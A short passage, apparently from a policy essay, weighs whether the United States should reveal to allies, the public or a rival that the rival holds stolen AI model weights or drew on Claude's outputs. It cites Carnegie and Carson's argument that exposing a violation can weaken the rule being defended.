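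Allies are harder to satisfy, because the United States would be asking them to give up sales of chips or chipmaking equipment based on a claim they could not check, a few months after the June order cut off their own companies without an explanation. Telling the public makes sense mainly when ordinary people have something to do, such as installing a patch, because otherwise an announcement mostly informs the rival.

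Publicity can also weaken the rule the accuser wants to defend. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing one state's violation may persuade others that the rule is collapsing and that they should break it too. A Chinese developer that read in February how much its competitors were getting from Claude might have drawn that conclusion, although nothing published so far shows that one did.

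The rival already knows it has the weights. An American official who raised the subject with the rival would probably get a denial and might lose the informant, so raising it is worthwhile only if the government has something to ask for.
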